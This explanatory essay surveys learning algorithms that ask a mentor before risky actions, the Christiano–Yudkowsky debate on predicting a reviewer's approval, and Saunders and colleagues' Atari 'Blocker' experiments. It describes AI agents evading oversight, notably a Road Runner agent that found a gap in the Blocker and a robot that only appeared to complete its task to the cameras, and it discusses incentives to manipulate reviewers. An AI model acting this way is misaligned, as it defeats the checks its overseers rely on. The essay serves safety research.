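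Under both assumptions, the following algorithm works. It starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives them equal weights. In each round it asks the mentor with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the input, and then lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently from the mentor. In the other rounds it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action it recommends. This part is a version of Hedge, a standard method for combining many predictors, and amounts to learning to predict the reviewer.

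Before the algorithm acts on a recommendation, it finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor gave the same answer. If that input is more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor and stores the reply. Otherwise it acts without asking. If an approval gate worked this way, a candidate could run without review only if the chosen policy recommended testing it and the reviewer had already approved something very similar.

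Hedge keeps down the number of mistakes, which is at most about $(d/\sigma)T\varepsilon$ apart from logarithms, where $d$ is the VC or Littlestone dimension. The distance check keeps down the cost of each one, since a wrong answer borrowed from a near neighbour adds a risk of at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ improves both but requires more queries. With $\varepsilon=T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, the bounds are

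$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\in O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}]\in O\!\left(T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\Bigl(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\Bigr)\right)$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. As $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a query go to zero.

The fraction of rounds with a query and the bound on regret both go to zero very slowly if a description has many dimensions. For a million rounds, the term $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ is 100,000 in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. These are the numbers of queries the algorithm makes at random, not counting any it adds for unfamiliar inputs. The safety guarantee also weakens with more dimensions. The term $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ is about 0.14 in one dimension and about 7 in ten. Since regret can't exceed 1, the bound for ten dimensions gives no guarantee at a million rounds,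 at least if the remaining constants are close to 1.

These are upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer queries, and in easy cases it needs far fewer. Suppose candidates are dangerous above some unknown temperature and arrive in random order. The learner could ask only about candidates between the hottest one the reviewer has approved and the coolest one the reviewer has refused. For a million candidates, that takes fewer than 30 queries on average, and the learner makes no mistakes unless the reviewer does.

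For one-dimensional inputs that may arrive in any order, Plaut and colleagues give a different algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in half when too many inputs have fallen into it. If the mentor's answers divide the line into at most $K$ stretches, the algorithm makes at most $(D+4)g$ queries and has regret of at most $2LKT/g^2$, where the user chooses $g$. With one temperature limit ($K=2$), a million rounds, and $L$ and $D$ equal to 1, setting $g$ to 20,000 limits regret to at most 1% and queries to at most 100,000.

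### When actions change what comes next

The model so far compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it leaves out part of the harm of a catastrophe, which is its effect on later inputs. A laboratory accident can destroy the equipment for all later experiments, and a learner that causes one shouldn't get credit for then acting sensibly in the damaged laboratory.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to environments where actions can be irreversible. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the learner can only guess which is which.

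In the extended model, the mentor and the learner start from the same state and then follow separate trajectories. Regret is the difference between the total rewards they collect. A learner that skips every candidate therefore has large regret if the reward measures useful discoveries and the mentor would have made some.

The proof has three steps. The first takes any good algorithm for ordinary prediction that sees the right answer in every round, and changes it to ask at random in about $k$ of the $T$ rounds and learn only from those. Its bound on errors becomes $T/k$ times the original bound for $k$ rounds. The second step makes the algorithm also ask for help with unfamiliar inputs, which turns it into one that avoids catastrophe, as before. The third step shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of this kind also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor, because it will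 probably pass through much the same states. If the algorithm's total added risk is at most $R$, its regret in reward is at most $(T+1)R$.

Both the regret and the number of queries are then of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and constants. For a million rounds, the query term is about 31,600 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten, both lower than in the 2024 paper. However, the bound on the added risk of catastrophe is weaker, with a main term of 0.03 in one dimension, compared with 0.01 before.

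Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that in high dimensions its bounds are "only barely sublinear". They suggest starting the learner with a set of existing examples, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. A search operator could probably do this, because laboratories keep records of past experiments. But these records would contain little information about kinds of candidate nobody has tried.

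### Bayesian learners that ask

A learner can start with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, instead of measuring distances between inputs.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised learner of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. At each step, it takes the most probable hypotheses until their probabilities add up to more than a set level $\beta$, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst outcome under any of these hypotheses is best. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if it would do sufficiently better than the cautious plan under those two hypotheses, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

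The true hypothesis must be in the set, which can be infinite. Given that, the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking goes to zero. There is also a safety theorem, which covers any event $E$ that is not too complex to compute, even if the designers never thought of it. The chance that the learner itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

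Here $\mu_E$ is the hypothesis that the world works as it really does until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. The learner initially gives this hypothesis probability $w(\mu_E)$. Until $E$ happens, evidence cannot favor the truth over $\mu_E$, so if $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the hypotheses the learner takes seriously. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner avoids it or leaves the decision to the mentor.

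The required caution can be extreme. If the learner starts by giving $\mu_E$ a probability of one in a million, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999 to keep the chance below 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period could raise this probability. But their results on performance and asking hold only in the limit and don't bound how many queries the learner makes along the way, and the general version is impractical to compute.

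The theorem poses a more basic problem for a search, because it covers good events as well as bad ones, and every discovery is something that has never happened before. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. The learner can still outperform the mentor by choosing the mentor's better actions more often. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a good action and a mediocre one, and the learner comes to prefer the good one. But the learner would probably miss any discovery that depends on trying something no expert would try.

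Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound for a learner that sometimes hands a decision to an advisor, in environments with inescapable traps. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a post on the same approach, the advisor only needs to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. The learner can then outperform its advisor. *More precise regret bound for DRL* derives a bound that depends on the advisor's chance of choosing such an action, the number of hypotheses, and how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

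Kosoy's analysis requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. As Plaut and colleagues observe, a learner with finitely many states can eventually ask about every state. But a search rarely proposes the same candidate twice. Its designers would also have to list the ways candidates might be dangerous and be sure that the list included the correct one, which would be hard for the kind of search that most needs human approval.

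### Starting from what is known to be safe

Some methods do without the mentor and begin from candidates that people already know to be safe. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It tries to maximise an unknown quantity without ever testing a candidate for which that quantity is below a safety limit $h$. After each test, SafeOpt updates a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for every candidate. It treats a candidate $x$ as safe if some candidate $x'$ that it already considers safe satisfies

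$$\ell(x')-L\,\|x-x'\|\ge h$$

where $\ell(x')$ is the lower end of the range for $x'$. Among the safe candidates that might be the best, or that might reveal others to be safe, it tests the one it is most uncertain about. The safe set grows outwards from the starting point.

If the unknown quantity is smooth enough, and the user knows how smooth, SafeOpt will with high probability never test an unsafe candidate. It will also come close to the best candidate it can reach safely. But it will never reach a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous one, even if the best candidates are there.

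SafeOpt also works only if the results of safe tests give warning of danger nearby. A chemist who raises the temperature of a reaction in small steps may see the pressure rise and stop in time, but not if every test looks normal until the explosion. Plaut and colleagues don't rely on such warnings, because their learner observes only the mentor's answers.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can always abstain at no risk. This setup is closer to a gate than the mentor model is. If the learner acts, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. It starts with the knowledge that acting is worthwhile at one familiar point and that the reward changes gradually with distance. Their algorithm abstains on every input farther than about $\ln T$ from that point. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cells and acts in each one until the results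 show that acting there does harm.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if all the inputs are far enough from the familiar point, because there is no safe way to find out whether acting is good or disastrous. The positive result offers limited reassurance about real catastrophes, because the learner does make harmful mistakes inside the trusted region, and the assumptions only limit how large they can be. Liaw and Plaut note that any loss in their model becomes tolerable over a long enough run, which is not true of a death.

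### How well a real search fits the assumptions

The learner in the mentor model asks whenever a candidate is far from earlier ones, so a search for novelty will keep prompting queries. In the bound for the 2024 algorithm, the number of queries about unfamiliar inputs grows with $D^n$, where $D$ is the distance the search covers and $n$ is the number of dimensions. Doubling the distance in ten dimensions increases this term about a thousandfold. The theorems are more encouraging for a search that makes many small changes to a few ingredients, because the reviewer's earlier answers will apply to most new candidates.

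Successful searches also concentrate on promising regions. If a search ends up proposing candidates from only a thousandth of the space, $\sigma$ can be at most 0.001, and the bound on the number of mistakes becomes at least a thousand times larger. The version of the theorem for adversarial inputs avoids this problem but requires the reviewer's policy to be simpler. Even policies that only set a temperature limit don't qualify if the temperature can take any value, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

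Local generalisation is probably the hardest assumption to meet. Changing one character in a program can make it delete the wrong directory, and a few degrees can turn a controlled reaction into a runaway one. If a candidate certain to cause a catastrophe is 0.001 away from one the reviewer would rightly approve, and the learner could apply that approval to the catastrophic candidate, $L$ must be at least 1,000. In the one-dimensional example with explicit constants, keeping regret below 1% would then require $g$ to be about 632,000. The bound on queries would exceed a million, which is no better than asking about every candidate.

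Plaut and colleagues reply to this kind of objection with a medical example. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not really similar, and a good description of the patient's situation would place them far apart. The learner doesn't need to know this description in full, as long as it can tell how far a new case is from earlier ones. This seems logically right, but it shifts the difficulty to measuring distance. A measure that reliably separates dangerous candidates from harmless ones that look alike already contains much of what the reviewer was supposed to supply. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of distance, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

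The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 37% chance of preventing every catastrophe, as in an earlier example, a learner with zero regret has the same 37% chance. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run, and that applications without one may be better avoided. Their mentor also follows a fixed policy, whereas a tired reviewer may approve a test in the evening that they would have refused in the morning.

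A mentor may find it harder to be safe when approving tests than in other settings. A surgeon or driver who takes over from a machine can act safely by sticking to what they know, but a reviewer has to judge proposals they would never have made. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they could be trusted never to stumble into it themselves.

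A learner might instead find out where its mentor tends to be wrong and correct for it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves that when a learner asks a fallible expert for answers and learns to correct them, its total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the average per round goes to zero. But the total may still grow, and the guarantee for the expected average assumes a limit on how much can go wrong in one round. This approach works for mistakes that the learner can survive making several times.

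## The argument over predicting the reviewer's answer instead of asking

The learners in these theorems are meant to be about as safe as the person they ask. People concerned about advanced AI have argued since 2012 over how safe that is and whether a program needs to ask if it can predict the answer.

### A person who reads the plan

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that a charity working on the dangers of AI had neglected an obvious safeguard, which was to have a program display its plan instead of executing it. He called such a program a tool. A tool calculates which action would best serve some aim and explains it to a person, whereas an agent also carries the action out. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly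 always separate the calculation from the action.

A search can't be purely a tool in this sense, because it has to run tests to get data. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend what data to collect and people could review its recommendations, which amounts to an approval gate. He expected people to drop steps of the review once they learned from experience that the program could do without them. This is reasonable for common errors. But if one candidate in 100,000 is dangerous, there is about a 90% chance that the first 10,000 include none, and the review will then look unnecessary even if it is needed.

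Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that people often can't check the plan. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn, its reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as promised. (Software now predicts the folding of many proteins well, but a reviewer who relies on it is trusting another program.)

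Requiring plans that people can understand creates a new problem, because what the program tells people affects what they do. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program that chose its explanations by their results might choose that one. Yudkowsky does not say that any particular failure is certain, and he admits that he has made little progress in stating precisely what a person's approval adds.

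In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that competition would remove people from decisions even if their involvement made the system safer. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions, and a rival that doesn't wait for a person will be faster. People also contribute less as programs improve. In chess games where players may consult computers, players at first chose most moves themselves. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost through their own mistakes, including misclicks. Gwern also argued that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that a program learns faster if it can choose its own data, as a search does.

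The argument about speed is strongest where decisions take microseconds. If an experiment takes three days and its approval takes an hour, dropping the approval makes the search less than 2% faster. Gwern also concedes that regulation and the fear of very bad outcomes may slow the move to autonomous systems, and approval gates are meant to prevent such outcomes.

### Asking rarely and guessing the rest

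Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to keep human judgement without the delay. He described it in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. Whenever the system needs a person's decision, it tosses a biased coin that has, say, a 0.001% chance of landing heads. It consults a person only if the coin lands heads, but either way it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Because the system can't foresee the toss, the occasional real answers are a fair sample for training and checking its predictions.

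With a million candidates, the reviewer would examine about ten, and could spend a week on each because the answer can come long after the decision. Christiano sees this as an advantage over ordinary approval, because the system can try to predict what a person would conclude after long thought rather than what they would say after a minute. He suggests testing whether the system's predictions match people's considered judgements better than people's own quick decisions do. If they do, relying on the prediction may be safer than asking a person for a hurried answer.

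However, the coin toss doesn't protect anyone from the candidate under review, because the test may already have run by the time the reviewer answers. Also, if one candidate in 100,000 is dangerous, the chance that ten reviews include a dangerous one is only about one in 10,000. The system would therefore have to learn about danger from other sources. Christiano thinks a sophisticated AI could do this, much as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" knows that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker system would have to ask more often. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also asks at random, but unlike Christiano's, it specifically asks about unfamiliar cases.

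Christiano defended predicting the reviewer's answer in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about AI systems that carry out limited orders. According to the article, one advantage of such systems is that they can ask their users before and during a task. Christiano objected that involving a person in every longer-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". The decisions can also multiply, because a reviewer may need an AI system's help to judge a candidate, and that system may need to refer decisions of its own to people, who need help in turn. If each decision raises ten more, there are a thousand at the third step.

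Christiano's "weak claim" compares a system that always asks with one that is the same except that it usually predicts the answer. The predicting system will not fail catastrophically unless

1. it makes an inaccurate prediction, or
2. the system that always asks would also fail catastrophically.

As long as every prediction matches the answer the person would have given, the predicting system receives the same answers and takes the same actions as the system that always asks. If the system that always asks causes a catastrophe with probability $c$, and the predicting system makes at least one wrong prediction with probability $e$, then the predicting system causes a catastrophe with probability at most $c+e$.

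Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous candidates, and the program predicts approval for 1% of the dangerous ones the reviewer would refuse. The program then misses at most 10.9% of dangerous candidates, nearly all because of the reviewer's mistakes. Here, replacing the reviewer with a prediction reduces safety only slightly and saves a great deal of time.

It would be hard to know that the program was this good, though. A program that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99.999% of the candidates in the example, but would stop none of the dangerous ones. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which a system understands what its users want so often that they stop watching for the exceptions. Users may be tempted to skip the check when the system is right 99% of the time, even though the task requires 99.999999%.

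Christiano also made a "strong claim" that, if the person behaves sensibly, a catastrophe requires either a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or a failure of the system that always asks. A system doesn't need to fully understand human values to predict that he would not give instructions that foreseeably lead to his own death. He also thought that a classifier could identify most instructions that a person would strongly object to. He made an exception for plans optimised to get past the classifier, but thought that plans should never be optimised that way.

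This can happen in a search without anyone intending it. The search abandons candidates that the classifier rejects and builds on the high-scoring ones it approves, so it will tend to find any high-scoring candidates that the classifier wrongly lets through. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Road Runner, and the agent found such errors in the classifier that was blocking its actions.

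### When the correct prediction is a mistaken yes

Yudkowsky raised an objection that applies even if the system's predictions are accurate. A system that looks for the best proposal a person would accept may find one that kills the person and still "correctly predict that you'd say 'yes'" to it. Other pressures in the system would have led it to a case where the person approves something extreme by mistake.

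For example, suppose a search can choose among a million candidates, and exactly one of them is dangerous but would get the reviewer's approval. If the search picked at random, it would have a one in a million chance of proposing that candidate. If it proposes the highest-scoring candidate that the reviewer will approve, it is certain to propose the dangerous one whenever that one scores highest. This is plausible because conditions that make a reaction faster can also make it harder to control. A reviewer who misses one in a thousand dangerous candidates drawn at random could miss nearly all of those that such a search proposes.

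This objection applies equally to asking a real person. If the prediction is correct, the person would have said yes, and the test would have gone ahead under an approval gate too. The weak claim therefore still holds, because the system that always asks would also have failed. But the claim is not evidence that such a system is safe. Christiano argued only that if people could build an AI that worked well with human involvement, they could build one that worked well with much less, provided it could predict people well enough.

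Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, but with conditions. One is that people must answer as they would if they had seen all the earlier questions. Someone who sees only the hundredth proposal may miss where the series is heading, which they might have noticed after reviewing the first 99. He also expected that most systems worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments, so on this view the weak claim is true but offers little comfort.

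His main reservation about the strong claim was that a prediction can be reasonable and still badly wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The mistake is obvious to the person, but the AI had no evidence for a different answer. Yudkowsky considers such cases the reason to keep people in the loop.

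Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagines an important remark that a person would make in at least one of 100 rounds. If the person has an independent 1% chance of making it in each round, the chance of making it at least once is 63%. A system that always acts on the most likely answer will never predict the remark, although each of its guesses has a 99% chance of being right. Drawing answers at random according to their predicted probabilities would solve this problem, but only if the probabilities were accurate.

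The remaining disagreement was partly about how much harm a wrong prediction does. Christiano thought most errors would be regrettable but not "malignant", meaning they would not lead an intelligent system to pursue goals alien to people. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature could destroy. Christiano's distinction is less reassuring for a search whose tests can kill someone than for the risk he had in mind. A program with no alien goals could still cause a catastrophic explosion by wrongly predicting that a reviewer would approve an explosive mixture.

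### Choosing what to ask

A system could ask the reviewer when its prediction is most likely to be wrong, instead of asking at random. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* covers several ways of doing this.

One approach is to detect when a person's past answers fit more than one rule. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old fable about a neural network that seemed to have learned to recognise tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Asking about borderline cases would not have revealed the mistake. The system would have shown its users patterns of medium brightness, they would have replied that these were not tanks, and it would have learned that tanks appear only in very bright pictures. It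 needed to detect that "tanks" and "sunny days" both fitted the examples, and ask its users which they meant.

Another approach is to stay close to approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* considers someone who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but so does the more cautious rule "odd numbers between 3 and 19". Similarly, an AI that has seen a few good burritos should make another much like them, using ordinary ingredients and cooking methods. Its users then don't have to think of every possible poison and show it a burrito containing each one. If a plan has to include an unusual step, the system can flag that step for a person to check.

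The candidate must actually be similar to the approved ones, not just look similar. A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems recounts how researchers trained a robot to put a block into a slot and to recognise success. The robot instead placed the block so that it only looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. The commenter believes the researchers fixed this by adding data on the position of the robot's joints.

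Christiano doubted that these problems needed separate solutions. He preferred to have people reject bad plans and let the system learn from the rejections, and he regarded which parts would be hard to learn as an empirical question. He also pointed out that a cautious system would be at a disadvantage against less cautious ones. Yudkowsky worried that the evidence might come too late, or that tests too similar to the training examples would make a system look safer than it was. Arbital concedes that a powerful optimiser might find dangerous cases even within a cautiously drawn boundary.

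A person still has to judge any case that either method flags, and the system may have an incentive to influence the answer. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that a system that follows instructions will by default expect to succeed more often when the instructions are easier. A search that does better when reviewers say yes has a similar incentive if it also learns how to describe its candidates to them.

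### A candidate that looks harmless

Suppose an automated search is trying to improve how a chemical is made in a reactor that is slowly fed one ingredient. It proposes running the reaction at 25°C instead of 45°C and changing nothing else. Cooling reduces unwanted by-products, so the change is worth testing. But at 25°C the ingredient reacts more slowly than it flows in, so it builds up. Once the mixture begins to warm, the accumulated ingredient reacts rapidly and releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. The change is therefore dangerous, even though a cooler reaction sounds safer.

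A hurried reviewer approves the test, and so does a program that accurately predicts hurried reviewers' answers. The reactor explodes in both cases, which is consistent with the weak claim. A program trained on the answers of reviewers who spent a day on each candidate and calculated the heat might have refused the test.

A real reviewer who had seen the earlier tests at 40, 35 and 30°C might have done better than the program, because they could have noticed that the mixture kept heating for longer each time after the flow stopped. A program trained on isolated reviews might still wrongly predict that the reviewer would approve the test.

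If the reviewer had previously refused only reactions that were too hot, the program would learn nothing about the danger of cool ones by asking about borderline temperatures. A program that looked for ambiguity might find that the refusals also fit another rule: refuse any reaction that could release heat faster than the reactor can remove it. The two rules give different answers for the cool reaction, so the program would ask. But the hurried reviewer would say yes again if it asked only whether 25°C was acceptable, so the question would have to mention the heat the reaction could release.

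If all the approved examples had been between 40°C and 60°C, a program that stayed close to them would flag the new candidate, though the reviewer might still approve it. Refusing everything outside that range would prevent this accident, but it would also prevent any discoveries at lower temperatures. A similar accident could still happen at 42°C if the search combined that temperature with a faster flow, even a flow rate that had been safe at 60°C.

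## Experiments in which a person blocked a learning agent's actions

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used three Atari games to test a program that predicts a reviewer's answers. Video games suit such a test because the catastrophes are imaginary and researchers can count how many the program fails to prevent. The agents playing the games used reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that earn more. Such an agent is carrying out a search, and each move is a small test.

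### How the Blocker took over

At each step, the agent proposed an action, and a person saw the proposal and the current screen. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. Otherwise the action went ahead. A lapse of attention therefore let a dangerous action through, whereas at an approval gate it would only cause a delay.

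William Saunders and Girish Sastry watched every frame themselves for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The system recorded each screen, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions.

The Blocker was a small neural network that scored each action and stopped any that scored above a threshold. A low threshold catches nearly all dangerous actions, but it can also stop so many harmless ones that the agent can hardly move and cannot learn the game. Saunders and colleagues' method starts with a very low threshold, to avoid misses, and raises it only until the agent can learn. The Blocker then took over from the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

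Nothing that happens in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers had to choose outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the agent was not allowed to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird was not allowed to die on the first level.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

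The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it on agents that had not supplied its training examples. One of these agents had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so it presumably kept trying to get in. This result suggests that one filter might serve several searches. However, the forbidden zone was the same strip of screen for every agent, while two chemical searches could easily involve different dangers.

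### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. A person blocked catastrophes at the start, as before, but afterwards every action went ahead and the agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the games.

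In Pong, the reason was that agents forgot what they had learned. An agent that has learned to stay out of the forbidden zone no longer receives penalties for entering it. Its neural network keeps changing as it learns other things, so it can lose the habit and relearn it only after another catastrophe. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

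To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often a blocked agent tried to enter the zone under different conditions.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the action it rated highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not help, but switching off learning did, as one would expect if forgetting was the cause. The evidence from Space Invaders is weaker because the learning method capped all rewards and penalties at the same size, so the penalty could not outweigh everything else.

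These results suggest that a search that is still learning may need its filter for as long as it runs, even if it has gone a long time without proposing anything dangerous.

### The agent that got past the Blocker

The first serious attempt at Road Runner went badly. Agents in this game often discover that if the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The agent could therefore benefit from any kind of death that the Blocker failed to recognise.

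The Blocker seemed to work for the first 16 million frames, apart from a few brief spikes in the death rate. The agent then found, by trial and error, a way to get past it. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data probably included few situations like this, and it failed to prevent the bird's death. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

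Saunders and colleagues looked for labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, partly by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person. After they spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

It is encouraging that so little human work made so much difference. But the researchers who made the mistakes had designed the task and knew exactly what to look for, and a Blocker trained on the decisions of tired employees would probably learn more mistakes. It is also worrying that the failure came after 800 times as many frames as the person had labelled, because a trial of ten million frames would have made the Blocker look much safer than it was.

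### What an example of danger costs

The Blocker needs examples of dangerous actions, and someone has to watch the agent until it has tried enough of them. Saunders and colleagues write the time this takes as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and 120 dangerous examples were enough. The product is a little over four hours.

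The ratio was this low only because the agent was still learning and kept entering the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would have taken far longer with an agent that already avoided the zone this well.

| | Beginner | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per dangerous one | 166 | 100,000 |
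| Watching time per dangerous example | 2.2 minutes | 22 hours |
| Watching time for 120 examples | 4.4 hours | about 110 days |

The job would take 110 days only if someone watched around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take more than 330 working days to teach a classifier that a paddle should not go near the bottom of a screen. Saunders and colleagues think that people need at least 0.1 seconds to process an observation, and even at that speed the job would take 333 hours.

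Finding each example of danger therefore takes more human labour when the agent is safer. This is a problem for the searches that most need a filter. In the earlier example, with one dangerous candidate in 100,000, the operator would have to review 12 million candidates to find 120 dangerous ones, which would take 100 working years at a minute each. A filter that saves labour only after people have done that much work may never be worth building.

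Collecting the examples is also dangerous. Outside a game, each of the 120 examples is an action that would cause a real catastrophe if the person didn't stop it. A person with a 1% chance of missing each one has only a 30% chance of stopping all 120. An operator can avoid this risk by taking examples from a simulator or from records of past accidents, if either contains the relevant dangers.

A person would have to watch for longer in more complex games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a character explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges, the learning methods of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. They conclude that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

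### Ways to reduce the labour

Saunders and colleagues suggest several remedies, most of which would change one term in the formula. A Blocker that learned from fewer examples would lower $N_{\text{cat}}$. People could help it learn by explaining why an action was catastrophic, but each label would take more time.

An agent that learned faster would reach all the dangerous parts of the game sooner, but it might also learn to avoid them sooner, which raises $\rho$. The researchers therefore propose agents that explore aggressively at first, perhaps in a simulation, to run into many catastrophes early. A real laboratory would need the simulation, because otherwise the operator would make the search more dangerous in order to train its safeguard.

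Another remedy is to let the person take breaks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could leave while the agent stays in rooms that the Blocker already handles well, and come back when the agent is about to enter a new one. But for every new kind of catastrophe, the algorithm that decides when to call the person must either block the action itself or make sure that the person is watching.

The condition is easier to meet if the algorithm stops everything unfamiliar, whether or not it looks dangerous. Saunders and colleagues mention a version in which the algorithm blocks any action that might lead somewhere new and sends it to a person to judge later, so nobody has to be on call. This amounts to an approval gate for novelty alone, and it has the same drawback as Plaut and colleagues' rule of asking about unfamiliar inputs.

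Finally, an agent could learn how its environment works by exploring the safe parts and then predict which actions would be catastrophic without trying them. Saunders and colleagues compare this to how chemists know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

### Dangers that a last-moment correction cannot prevent

The three games made the reviewer's job unusually easy. The danger was visible on the screen just before it happened, and a different move at the last moment would avoid it. The researchers chose the catastrophes for this reason. They did not, for example, forbid the Pong agent to lose a point, because by the time a loss is obvious it is often too late to prevent, and the mistake that caused it may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The reviewer needed no skill at playing the games.

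The successes in Pong and Space Invaders therefore show only that a classifier can take over a very simple judgement. They provide little evidence about whether people or classifiers would recognise a hidden danger like the one in the earlier example of the cooled reactor, where there may be no safe action left to substitute once the mixture starts to run away. The failures are more informative, because if a learning agent can get around a filter for obvious dangers, there is little reason to expect a filter for subtle ones to do better.

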